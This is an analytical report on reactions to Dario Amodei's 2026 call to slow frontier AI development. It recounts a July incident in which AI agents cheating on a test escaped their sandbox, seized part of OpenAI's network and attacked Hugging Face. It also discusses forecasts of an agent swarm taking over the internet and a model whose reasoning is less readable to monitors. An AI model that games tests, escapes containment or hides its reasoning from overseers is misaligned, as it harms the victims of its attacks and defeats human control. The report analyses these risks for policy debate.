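Amodei worries that in 6–12 months (March to September 2027, counting from publication) a stronger version of the July swarm could be "capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under a single controller, and a persistent one survives efforts to remove it. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects the possible scale to keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary guardrails. He appears to mean technical safeguards as well as rules.

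Amodei's wording is more cautious than the coverage suggested. He worries about what such a swarm could do, assuming it would be more capable than the one in July and about as badly aligned. Franzen's opening paragraph gave the time as "within half a year", which is only the near end of the range.

The known incidents support parts of the forecast. In July, agents found a previously unknown flaw in the system meant to isolate them, then organized an attack on another company without any person directing it. Franzen also cites a Reuters report, published the day before the essay, that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems in May. RubyGems is a repository from which programmers download ready-made software, and researchers linked the agents to hundreds of malicious packages there. The RubyGems case may matter more for this forecast than the Hugging Face one, because a bad package in a popular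 repository can spread to many computers whose owners had no contact with the attacker.

These incidents fall far short of control of the internet. The July agents broke into parts of two companies' systems. The internet connects billions of devices that run many kinds of software under many owners, so a swarm would need a large supply of unknown flaws to control it, or a few in software that nearly everyone uses. Amodei expects faster progress to close this gap within a year. He may be right, since hacking ability improved quickly in 2026, but the July attack doesn't show how fast it will keep improving.

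The takeover would also have to last, and Hugging Face had contained the July intruders. Frontier models need data-center hardware, so a developer that noticed its agents attacking the internet could switch most of them off. To survive that, the agents would have to copy themselves to other powerful machines or leave behind ordinary malicious software that kept working without them. The second route seems easier, and the history of the wiki suggests that agents can stay unnoticed in neglected parts of the internet for some time. Defenders would also be improving. Amodei wrote in November that well-built AI is likely to be among the best protections against carelessly built AI.

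The forecast also assumes that AI agents would have a reason to take over the internet. The July agents were trying to cheat on a test, which would hardly require that, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure the most they could do. Neither point is very reassuring. The agents went on to seize part of OpenAI's own network, which suggests that a narrow goal can lead to a wide attack, and companies will want to run the same kind of test on each stronger model. Still, the forecast does not mean that every new model is only months from trying to take over the internet.

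The damage figure is the weakest part. Amodei gives it in parentheses with no calculation, and he says the economic damage in July was minimal. A botnet that controlled much of the internet could plausibly cost hundreds of billions of dollars if it interrupted banking, logistics or hospitals for long, but far less if it stayed dormant, as many botnets do.

Olson noted Amodei's "tendency to exaggerate", citing his earlier warning of a white-collar bloodbath, but still found the prospect alarming. The forecast will be hard to score when it expires in September 2027, because if nothing has happened, that could mean either that models never gained the capability or that developers kept capable models under control. Testing whether frontier models can spread through a large simulated network would be a better way to find out than waiting for a disaster.

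The timeline is also a problem for the plan. The Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) questioned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* whether the measures address the risk that Amodei describes, writing, "It's not clear to me they do." If a dangerous swarm could exist by the spring or autumn of 2027, only the evaluators were likely to be in place in time. The agreement among companies needed legal support, and talks with China could easily take longer than a year. Evaluators might notice the warning signs of another swarm, which would be useful, but nothing that Anthropic committed to on 12 September would delay the model that produced it.

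### Critics who wanted a halt

Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, thought the remedy was much too small for the danger. In television interviews the day after the essay appeared, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon, who had written that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Olson argued that if Amodei truly agreed, he would halt his company's most advanced research, above all its work on agents that can create their own successors. OpenAI's agents had just escaped from a sandbox, the kind of isolated computing environment in which researchers in this area say they can work safely. Olson found the essay vague apart from its call for embedded auditors, which she said "kicks the can down the road".

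She pointed out that scientists have stopped dangerous work before. In 1974, leading biologists called a voluntary moratorium on certain gene-splicing experiments because they feared the hazards. The example shows that researchers can hold back before a disaster forces them to. But the moratorium covered only some experiments, and AI companies have far more money at stake than those biologists had.

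Olson argued that Anthropic could give up the race to superintelligence and still be extremely valuable as a duller company that helps customers install existing AI. Many businesses would rather have small, cheap models than the most powerful ones, she wrote, and OpenAI had cut the price of its smaller Luna model by 80 percent in July as corporate customers watched their spending. Much of the value still to come from AI lies in putting the technology of the last two years to use. This is a good reply to anyone who says that a halt would ruin Anthropic, but it does not show that a halt by Anthropic alone would make the world much safer.

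Anthropic had made that point before, saying in a passage Downes quotes from the technology newsletter The Deep View that a pause by one lab would change "who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that was missing. Amodei adds in his essay that if careful companies do not build AI, its benefits may be lost or authoritarian powers may end up with the technology. He argues that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work while preserving their commercial position and the United States' lead. These are serious answers to Olson's call for Anthropic to stop by itself, but they are much weaker against calls for everyone to stop together, because a joint halt would not hand the lead to a rival either.

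One of those people, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, compared the industry to a car going 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In those terms, Amodei proposed slowing to about 50, and Häggström replied, "You need to stop the car!" The comparison supports stopping if the driver can see nothing, because a slower car would still go over the edge, only a little later. If the driver can see a few meters ahead, a low enough speed leaves time to brake. When Amodei calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight", he is in effect claiming that researchers can now see something, though Häggström evidently doubts that they can see enough.

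In December, Häggström (2026) decided in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that even 50 had been too generous, and revised the proposed speed to 85. Amodei had by then announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic would not use a model that advances the frontier for research aimed at making future models more capable during the first 14 days after training it. Häggström assumed, optimistically in his own view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement took off. At 14 days each, the waiting adds up to twelve weeks. The real delay would probably be shorter, because Anthropic's staff and its older models could continue the same research in the meantime. The wait is a fair measure of what Anthropic was willing to do alone, but a poor measure of what Amodei would accept from an agreement that bound everyone, since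 he called it a "first small step".

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that also works on plans for slowing AI, set out a fuller alternative. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the group's reply to the November essay, calls for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. The two countries would then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. American companies would resume only if those talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, and they would then go as slowly as they could without falling behind.

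Lifland disagrees with Amodei largely about how long alignment will take. Lifland's group thinks it will take many years, not one or two, to know with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. It expects this to take far longer than the American lead over China will last, so it sees no way to make the risk very small without an international agreement. In September Amodei claimed only that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, which could still leave a good deal of risk. By November he wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and Lifland was right to object that this claim needs much more support.

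In the November essay, Amodei rejected the call for a halt. He wrote that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei tends to assert, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Without such an argument, outsiders cannot easily tell what evidence would lead Anthropic to stop.

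## 12 to 17 September: what Altman, Musk and Google's scientists said

Within hours of Amodei's essay, newspapers reported that his main rivals agreed with him. Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, a New York Times report, wrote that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all agreed "on the need for a slower pace". The headline of a story by Bates (2026), *'Dario is right'*, attributed those three words to both Musk and Altman, as did 刘 (2026) in *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练*, a report for Yicai. Only Musk wrote them, while Altman wrote and promised more, and Hassabis was more guarded.

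### Altman's pledge and Musk's three words

Altman replied on X on 12 September, the same day as the essay. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) wrongly dates the reply a day later. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," Altman wrote, adding that this had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. He called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea", said "we will do the same" and promised details soon. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) overstates the offer by describing access like that of OpenAI's "top employees".

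Altman's promise about evaluators was definite. Presumably "the same" meant Anthropic's terms, which according to Constantin included desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish findings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) judges that the scheme OpenAI set up in November fell short of these terms. Altman was much vaguer about speed. He did not say what OpenAI would slow down or by how much, and the company had released GPT-6 Astra only nine days before.

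Access may also achieve less than it seems to. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, worried later that month that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" assumed more than the science could yet support. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies do not state their claims about risk in a form that outsiders can cleanly confirm or refute. A model may also do well on alignment tests because it learned in training to game them. An evaluator with a badge and a laptop could probably confirm that OpenAI had delayed a training run, but would find it much harder to say whether the resulting model was safe.

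In his post, Altman did not ask any government to act. His comments on government action come mostly from late July, just after the attack. He said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and he told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to harden itself, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 29 July he talked to reporters in the corridors of Congress, and Mowshowitz collected their notes in *AI #179 Part 2*. Altman was open to mandatory testing of models before release, but said the "right version matters a lot". He said independent auditing at the federal level "makes a lot of sense", but would not discuss particular bills. Asked whether he would raise deceleration with the White House, he replied, "I wouldn't use the word deceleration", and said they had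 talked about the need to pace AI as models become more capable.

Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in those talks Altman had discussed building the tools to pace AI, so that the government could choose to use them later. He also called the employees' July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, "very important" and said that OpenAI researchers had helped to shape it. The employees had asked Washington to support an international effort, so Altman seems to have wanted the government's help chiefly with coordination between countries. His remarks on domestic testing and auditing, made in answer to reporters' questions, show that he would accept some new rules, but he was not campaigning for them.

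Musk's reply to Amodei was only three words long, "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). It contained no proposal or commitment. A generous reader could take it as support for all three of Amodei's steps, including the one that would put outside evaluators inside SpaceXAI, but Musk did not say he would let any in. His record does little to clarify whether he would. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments and announced his own AI company a few months later.

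Musk's staff had been mostly absent from the July statement too. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz called Musk's company "conspicuously missing" among the signatories. His post also reproduces Andrew Trask's count from the evening of 28 July, which divides each company's signatures by its number of employees on LinkedIn. About 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. LinkedIn gives only a rough headcount, and organizers seem to have concentrated on senior staff, but these factors don't easily explain such a large gap between Anthropic and the others.

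### Hassabis, Legg and the DeepMind Institute

Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind and is chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, also answered on X. He wrote that the "direction is correct" but that the details needed refining, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). He endorsed the aim, so Isaac could fairly count him as a supporter. But those details include who decides how much slowing is enough, and his statement does not commit Google to anything.

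Legg was more reserved, telling the Financial Times that Amodei's idea was "interesting directionally" and "worth considering", according to Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (16 September 2026). 凤凰网's Chinese account of the same interview, *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), adds that he thought AI was improving very fast and that the industry must not let capabilities get ahead of safety. He also wanted a serious discussion of how a slowdown would work in practice.

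According to both accounts, Legg was considering the idea of a slower *release* of frontier models. Amodei had asked more broadly for slower improvement in what the models can do. The difference matters because a company can hold a model back from the public and still use it to build the next one, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release. Someone could therefore favor slower releases and reject most of Amodei's plan. But Legg had signed the July statement, so he was already on record as wanting the means to slow development itself.

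Legg wanted safety work to stay ahead of AI models, but he also thought the industry was overselling them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had announced the start of the AGI era when GPT-6 Astra came out, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had said that AGI was here. Legg thought these claims were premature and doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own definition of AGI, a system able to do most economically valuable mental work. He kept to his earlier forecast of a 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028.

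Legg gave the interview as Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI that he directs with Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive. Its launch essay lists hacking and biological risks as present concerns and mentions the possible "loss of control in future self-improving systems". In another essay on the platform, Hassabis proposes a framework for testing frontier models. The institute says this approach "supports innovation and incentivizes responsible behavior", which could describe either a voluntary or a compulsory scheme. The essays do not bind the company, and the institute warns readers not to take them as Google's official view.

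### Shah and Dragan on GPT-6 Astra

In *The case for reasoning transparency*, one of the first essays, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind argued that AI companies must keep their models' reasoning readable. They saw a worrying decline in the readability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning.

They are concerned about the chain of thought, the written reasoning that researchers can search for signs of scheming or deception. Astra reportedly does some of its thinking outside this text. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI built part of the model with a method called "recurrent depth" or "looped Transformers". An ordinary language model passes its data once through a stack of layers for each fragment of text it produces, so a long piece of reasoning has to pass through many written fragments. A looped model sends the data through some of the same layers several times before it writes anything,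 so it can do more work per fragment, and the extra work exists only as numbers inside the model. The method is attractive because it lowers costs by using less computing power for each request, and customers had been complaining about prices.

Shah and Dragan work for a competitor, so their criticism should be treated with care, but OpenAI's own tests support it. In its safety document for Astra, quoted by Gizmodo, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". OpenAI said it would add monitoring of the chain of thought to catch misbehavior, but this can catch dangerous reasoning only if the model writes it down.

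Shah, who leads DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment, is not habitually alarmist either. In an interview with Wiblin, he disagreed with the many safety researchers who expect AI to end up with catastrophically wrong goals unless people make a massive effort to prevent it. He saw "no particularly compelling argument" that this would happen by default.

The essay's case for regulation is that competition may weaken a company's reasons to keep its models transparent. The history of the issue supports this fairly well. In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called readable reasoning a "fragile" opportunity and recommended that developers consider how their design decisions would affect it. Dragan and Legg co-wrote the paper, as did Mark Chen and Pachocki of OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, noted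 how many of the people now arguing about Astra had written that warning together. Fourteen months after the paper, OpenAI released a less readable model while its chief scientist was still worrying in public about the loss of readability. OpenAI may well have considered the effect and decided that the efficiency was worth it, in which case it could have followed the voluntary recommendation and still made its model less readable.

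According to the Chinese account, Shah and Dragan thought companies could keep building more capable models as long as they designed in transparency from the start. They did not ask for a general slowdown. Their approach could cost less than Amodei's plan and be easier to write into a rule, because regulators could require a company to measure readability before and after a design change. But it would not address some of his worries. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote many messages to one another, and OpenAI failed to act on the ones it saw.

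### The researchers who left

By then some of DeepMind's safety researchers had decided to leave. Josh Engels announced on 13 September that he was joining METR, the nonprofit evaluator, after turning down jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI. "There are no adults in the room," he said in an interview quoted by 刘. He had long put the chance of losing control of AI above 20 percent, and he thought recent models were becoming less aligned. He worried most about recursive self-improvement, because nobody yet knew how to make AI safe enough to start it. He wanted companies to limit capabilities to a level they could align. At METR he would study where misalignment comes from during training and whether the industry was on course to fix it.

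Bilal Chughtai also resigned from DeepMind, warning on X that AI could kill everyone (וייזברג, *חוקר מגוגל דייפמיינד מזהיר*, 15 September 2026). He thought AI's capabilities were growing faster than people's ability to control them, and he called for slower development and more transparency. He and Engels had both co-written *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, 2025), which explained why DeepMind's team studying the inner workings of models had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer them and turned to more practical problems. That change makes the two men's doubts about control more credible, though it does not prove that models are beyond understanding.

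Joe Benton, who had led Anthropic's team on scalable oversight, left for METR at almost the same time. Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI that is smarter than they are. Benton said that companies were racing to build machines smarter than any human and that "we" might not survive it. He thought they spent too little on safety, and he worried that a company could lose control of its systems, or see AI research accelerate enormously, without telling anyone. In his view, the public heard about the Hugging Face attack only because the agents had reached the open internet.

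This is a good argument for compulsory incident reporting, though Benton presented it as something the public should demand. His move also complicates METR's position, because Anthropic had just promised evaluators like METR a permanent place inside the company, and critics already thought METR was too close to the people it would be checking. Benton ran one of Anthropic's safety teams, so he will know where to look for problems, but he may also be judging the work of friends.

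*Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026), John Thornhill's column in The Straits Times, treated the succession of departures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as a reason to pay attention. Resignations are a biased sample, because researchers who are content with their employer's safety work rarely say so on X. 刘 also cautions that much of the alarming behavior they cite came from deliberately extreme tests. But the worry was not confined to people who were leaving, since Hubinger and Marks had said similar things the week before while keeping their jobs at Anthropic.

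### Who asked for what

Microsoft issued a code of conduct on 14 September. A company can adopt such a code without government involvement, so the code alone does not mean Microsoft was asking for new rules.

The table sets out the positions by 17 September, including earlier statements where they help. A blank means that no clear statement was found.

| Person or company | Backs slower development | Backs new domestic rules | Backs international coordination | Makes a concrete commitment |
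|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei (Anthropic) | Yes | Yes, including compulsory access for evaluators | Yes | Evaluators with employee-like access |
| Altman (OpenAI) | Yes, without saying how much | Open in July to mandatory testing and federal auditing | Yes, through his support for the July statement | Evaluators with employee-like access |
| Musk (SpaceXAI) | Yes, by agreeing with Amodei | | | |
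| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Direction "correct", details need refining | Proposes a testing framework, not clearly compulsory | | |
| Legg (Google DeepMind) | Slower releases "worth considering" | | Signed the July statement | |
| Shah and Dragan (Google DeepMind) | Not if models stay transparent | See a role for regulation of transparency | | |
| Engels (left Google DeepMind) | Yes | | | |
| Chughtai (left Google DeepMind) | Yes | | | |
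| Benton (left Anthropic) | | Wants more transparency, names no law | | |
| Microsoft | | | | Code of conduct |

"Calls for more government oversight" fairly describes Amodei's position as a whole, but not every part of it. His antitrust waiver would have the government restrict companies less, and he wanted officials to permit talks between rivals without having to take part themselves. He could not have sought such a waiver from the European Union, which, as Constantin explains, abolished individual exemptions of this kind in 2004.

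The phrase "calls for AI oversight" fits what Altman said in July better than what he wrote in September, when his only firm promise was something OpenAI could do by itself. It fits Musk only if his three words applied to the whole essay. Hassabis and Legg were responding to a proposal about speed, and their qualified support for slowing down does not show how much power they would give a regulator. In July, Legg signed a request for government help in building tools, which is less than asking the government to supervise his company.

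Shah and Dragan came closest among Google's scientists to asking for oversight, but only on one narrow question and in their own names. Engels, Chughtai and Benton trusted the companies least and wanted the most outside scrutiny. Engels and Benton went to METR, a nonprofit, to provide it, but METR has no legal power to make a company stop.

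## 13 and 14 September: Trump's remarks in Ireland and his Truth Social posts

Trump first responded to Amodei's essay on Sunday, 13 September, the day after it appeared. He was watching the Irish Open at his golf resort in Doonbeg when a reporter asked whether the AI industry should slow down or be regulated. "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," he replied, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). But he thought "a lot of negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". He wanted to keep America's lead over China, because "whoever wins AI wins".

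Trump presumably meant rules for the industry when he said "guardrails", since that was the question, but he gave no example. He also did not explain who the negative forces were, as MPR News noted in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force*, took him to mean anyone who wanted a slowdown. That group now included the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, three of the companies Trump was relying on to beat China.

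Trump also suggested that winning the race would help with the risks. This has some merit, because the country with the strongest models can study their dangers first. But the attack on Hugging Face began inside a leading American company, and a longer lead over China would not have prevented it.

On his way back to Washington, Trump sounded milder. He told reporters he would not downplay concerns about AI and expected "more good than bad" from it, according to ABC7 New York's *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk* (2026). Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, expected officials in charge of cybersecurity and science policy to meet that week to discuss what to do next. He also thought Trump would want to hear from worried members of Congress.

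Trump's earlier remarks gave reason to doubt that this was an opening for new rules. On Thursday, 10 September, he had dismissed fears of human extinction outright as he left Dallas, Stanciuc reported. He had met Altman privately that week on the sidelines of the Republican midterm convention in Dallas, according to an anonymous source cited in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

### Monday's posts

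On 14 September Trump posted about AI on Truth Social at least six times. Reese (2026), in *Donald Trump's High IQ Hoax*, gives the times of six posts and counts a seventh, which would have come in the evening. Reese is a fierce opponent of Trump, and the newsletter's description of a "full-blown meltdown" is not reliable evidence of his state of mind. The list of post times is more useful, and it roughly matches other accounts. Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026) says that three late-afternoon posts appeared within 20 minutes, while Reese's times show a span of 23 minutes.

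In his first post, at 9:58 a.m. Eastern time, Trump wrote that the only control or guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the United States already had one. In that post or the next, he alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers and added that "the only one that is happy about it is China". *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors'* (Hampton, 2026) quotes the warning that followed: "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers, BEWARE!" At 11:23 he wrote that the country was leading in AI "by a lot" and told people not to "kill the Golden Goose".

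The 1:33 p.m. post contained most of the checkable claims. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and grouped it with the Russia investigation, Ukraine and his two impeachments. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". *'I am the Hoax Buster'* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also claimed Chinese leader Xi Jinping had "just announced" a hands-off policy toward AI. He complained that Google wanted to build "a massive Plant in Finland" because American permits were too hard to get. He predicted that AI and data centers would do more for the economy than oil, gold, diamonds or the internet, and that "brilliantly run Destructive Forces" would not stop them during his term.

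At 4:30 Trump called the people warning about AI "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause" and said the public would soon learn that they worked for people who did not have the country's best interests in mind. Four minutes later he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and mocked the idea that robots would be "marching into our Cities". At 4:53 he again compared the fear of an AI takeover with global warming, Russia, Ukraine and the impeachments, and blamed all of them on "Radical Left Dumocrats".

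Trump made two further claims that day that matter more for policy than the insults do. He said that the government already had the criminal and regulatory powers to deal with AI companies, and that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things.

Stan reports that Trump's posts mentioned Amodei, and Trump also named Anthropic, Google and Xi. No account quotes him naming Altman or Musk, though both had publicly agreed with Amodei two days before. His question about the leaders of an industry must have included Altman. The administration's long quarrel with Anthropic probably explains why he singled out Amodei.

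On Sunday Trump said that guardrails were possible, but on Monday he wrote that the country needed none except himself. This was less of a change than it seems, because he had already suggested in Ireland that the warnings were baseless. ABC News connects the Monday post to a line from his 2016 campaign, "I alone can fix it." Vice President JD Vance was more careful, telling reporters that day that there were obviously risks to AI and that the administration was "concerned" by them.

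### The call to Jensen Huang

Trump also called Jensen Huang that afternoon. Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train and run frontier models. He was on stage in Los Angeles at the All-In Summit, an event held by the hosts of a technology podcast, and put the president on speaker for the audience. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump told him, adding that "the whole thing is a hoax" (Scribner, 2026, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*).

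Trump said resistance to AI was playing into the hands of people who did not want it to happen. "And that could be political people. It could also be China," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). He criticized states that refuse permits for data centers, saying the centers make people and states rich, and called AI "the oil of the next 20, 25 years". Huang agreed with him and promised that every industry, company and state would benefit from America's AI race.

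Huang was more moderate when he was not talking to Trump. He called predictions that AI could end the world "not grounded in science" and thought the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety. But he praised Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, for "great courage", and said companies should take whistleblowers seriously. He also said an AI company should pause or pace its work if it felt it was out of control.

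Huang, the ally Trump had chosen to call, conceded a good deal in that last remark and did not treat the whole subject as a hoax. OpenAI's agents had seized part of the company's own network in July, so at least one company had recently met something like Huang's condition. Huang would leave each company to judge for itself, whereas Amodei wanted outsiders to check and rivals to slow down together.

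Huang also has an obvious financial interest, since Nvidia has gained more than any other company from the building of data centers. Its shares fell 3.4 percent that day as investors worried about a slowdown. The week before, he had suggested that computer security companies benefit from alarm about AI, saying, "What better way to create demand than to create a problem." By the same reasoning, Nvidia benefits when people are not alarmed about AI.

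### Whom the "conspiracy" covers

Taken literally, a conspiracy against "AI and Data Centers" is an odd charge to bring against Amodei or Altman, whose companies need enormous data centers and keep asking for more. The charge fits local opponents much better. Across the country, residents of both parties were objecting to the loss of farmland and water and to rising electricity bills, and many communities were trying to block new sites.

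Hampton reads the posts as an attempt to present Americans who oppose AI and data centers as agents of China. The idea was already circulating among Republicans. In June, Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign influence behind the opposition to data centers, alleging a network led by the Chinese Communist Party.

ABC News interprets the conspiracy more broadly, as any effort to limit the technology. The rest of the day's posts support this reading. Trump's question about industry leaders concerned the executives, and his "Revolutionaries" were people warning about AI, whom Reese takes to include scientists and executives. "Leakers" is a poor description of people who object to a warehouse at a town meeting. It could well refer to employees who talk about what happens inside AI companies, though Trump did not say.

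He most likely meant both groups and saw no need to separate them, but they want different things. A family worried about its electricity bill may have no opinion on whether AI could escape human control, and Amodei wants safer models but does not object to data centers. Trump offered no evidence that the two groups had coordinated, or that either was working with China.

Kevin O'Leary, an investor who is planning a data center in Utah, made the best-known claim of Chinese involvement when he said that China was paying the protesters there. Hampton reports that he later conceded he had "no evidence", and that two groups he named sued him and Fox for defamation. A Gallup survey that year refutes the claim that only China was pleased by the resistance, since 71 percent of Americans, including 63 percent of Republicans, opposed having a data center in their area. The question was about nearby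 data centers, so the survey is weak evidence of what people think about AI itself.

Two days after the posts, the Justice Department published an unusual notice reminding citizens and noncitizens that anyone who carries out public activity as the agent of a foreign power must register with the government or face up to five years in prison. The journalist Ken Klippenstein connected the notice with Trump's posts and argued that its real targets were ordinary Americans. The timing makes that a reasonable suspicion, but the department did not mention AI or data centers in the notice, and it wrote that it respects the right to speak publicly.

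The notice resembles a summary of the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, which applies to people who act at the request or under the direction of a foreign government or other foreign entity. People who oppose a data center for their own reasons are not foreign agents under that law, even if China likes the result, but a threat of prosecution can still frighten them.

### The charge of a hoax

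When Trump used the word "hoax", he was predicting that AI will not take over the world and accusing the people giving the warnings of deceiving the public. Nobody can check the prediction yet, but there is some evidence about whether the accusation is true.

Several of them had acted against their own financial interest. Coxon had given up his unvested Anthropic shares. MPR News reported that Altman told Fortune he would delay selling OpenAI's shares to the public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. These decisions make a deliberate fraud unlikely, though they do not prove that either man is right about the danger, and Altman may have had other reasons for waiting. The July attack was also real, since its victim was the first to disclose it.

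Trump's own administration had treated frontier models as potentially dangerous. He had ordered agencies in June to test how well models can hack, and the Commerce Department had restricted Anthropic's models out of the same concern. In his essay, Amodei described a swarm of agents causing disaster by breaking into computers, which is a larger version of the problem Trump had ordered officials to measure. Trump's position was not strictly contradictory, since someone can believe that AI helps hackers and still think a takeover absurd.

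Trump's comparisons do not support his case. The evidence that human activity is warming the planet is overwhelming. The special counsel Robert Mueller found that Russia interfered in the 2016 election, though he did not establish that Trump's campaign conspired with it. The House of Representatives impeached Trump twice, and the Senate acquitted him both times. Even if every item on his list had been a fraud, that would not be evidence about AI.

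In his remark about bankruptcy, Trump also exaggerated what the executives wanted. A long halt might ruin a company that had borrowed heavily on the promise of fast growth, but neither Altman nor Amodei had asked for one. Late on Sunday, Altman had gone further than in his reply to Amodei and written that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework with "consistent safety requirements for frontier AI". He liked the idea of independent auditors and saw no need to wait for a law before starting. He accepted that pacing had drawbacks but thought it "well worth this cost". Industries have sought regulation before, sometimes to keep out competitors.

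### What existing law could stop

Trump's most substantial claim, as KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe* summarized it, was that existing guardrails let the United States regulate and prosecute AI companies. He spoke of using "our already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System" against "BAD" actors. He was partly right. Officials can use several laws against an AI company, and had done so that summer, but no federal law gives an agency general authority to approve or stop a frontier model.

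Export control is the strongest of these. The Commerce Department can require a license before a company sends sensitive technology abroad, and releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States legally counts as an export. In June, such a requirement made Anthropic take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline for everyone. The department needed only a letter to impose it, so this power works quickly. Using it would also disrupt work inside the AI companies, which employ many researchers from other countries.

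However, export law does not prohibit an American company from training a dangerous model or letting its American staff use it. It generally does not cover software that anyone can freely download, and a license requirement cannot recall copies already made, so it is of little use once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

The main law on computer crime is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It works well against a person who deliberately uses a model to break into someone else's system, and in June Trump had told the Attorney General to give such cases priority. It works much less well when nobody intended the break-in, because the central offenses require someone to have knowingly or intentionally gained access without permission. In July the agents broke in without instructions from anyone at OpenAI. Since prosecutors cannot charge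 a model, they would have to show that a person at the company had the necessary intent, and overlooking warning signs is unlikely to be enough. Victims can sue under the same law, but they too have to show that someone violated it.

Ordinary civil law covers some of this gap. A company whose product causes harm through carelessness can owe very large damages. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, wrote that weekend that AI companies face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a serious cyberattack. This liability gives them a reason to be careful. But courts usually award damages after the harm, and even a very rich company could not pay for the worst outcomes that Amodei and Coxon fear.

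The government can also refuse to buy from a company. Federal contracts are valuable, and the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk also threatened its business with other contractors. But a blacklisted company can still train any model and sell it to other customers. The Pentagon had used its buying power to demand fewer limits on how the military could use Anthropic's model, so the episode is a poor example of procurement making AI safer.

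Congress wrote the president's emergency powers for purposes other than regulating AI. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares a national emergency can block many transactions, but the threat must come wholly or largely from abroad and the transactions must involve a foreign interest. The act could help against a Chinese model but would be a bad fit for one that an American company trains and runs in the United States. The Defense Production Act is mainly about production, though Biden also relied on it for the reporting rules in his 2023 order.

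The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire communication facilities during a war or the threat of one. Lawyers have long disputed how this power applies to the internet, and it is not obvious that a data center counts as one of these facilities. If a president ordered a company to switch off a model and no law authorized the order, the company could cite the Supreme Court's 1952 ruling that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War.

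In practice, the government's informal influence may matter more than any of these laws. OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models in June because officials asked it to. A company that wants government contracts, export licenses and permits for data centers has good reason to agree to such requests. During a visible emergency, most companies would probably shut down a dangerous model at the president's request, and many would do so before he asked.

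The biggest gap, which the July attack exposed, concerns models that a company uses only internally. Officials may not know that such a model exists. A 2025 California law fills a small part of this gap by requiring large developers to report the most serious safety incidents to a state office.

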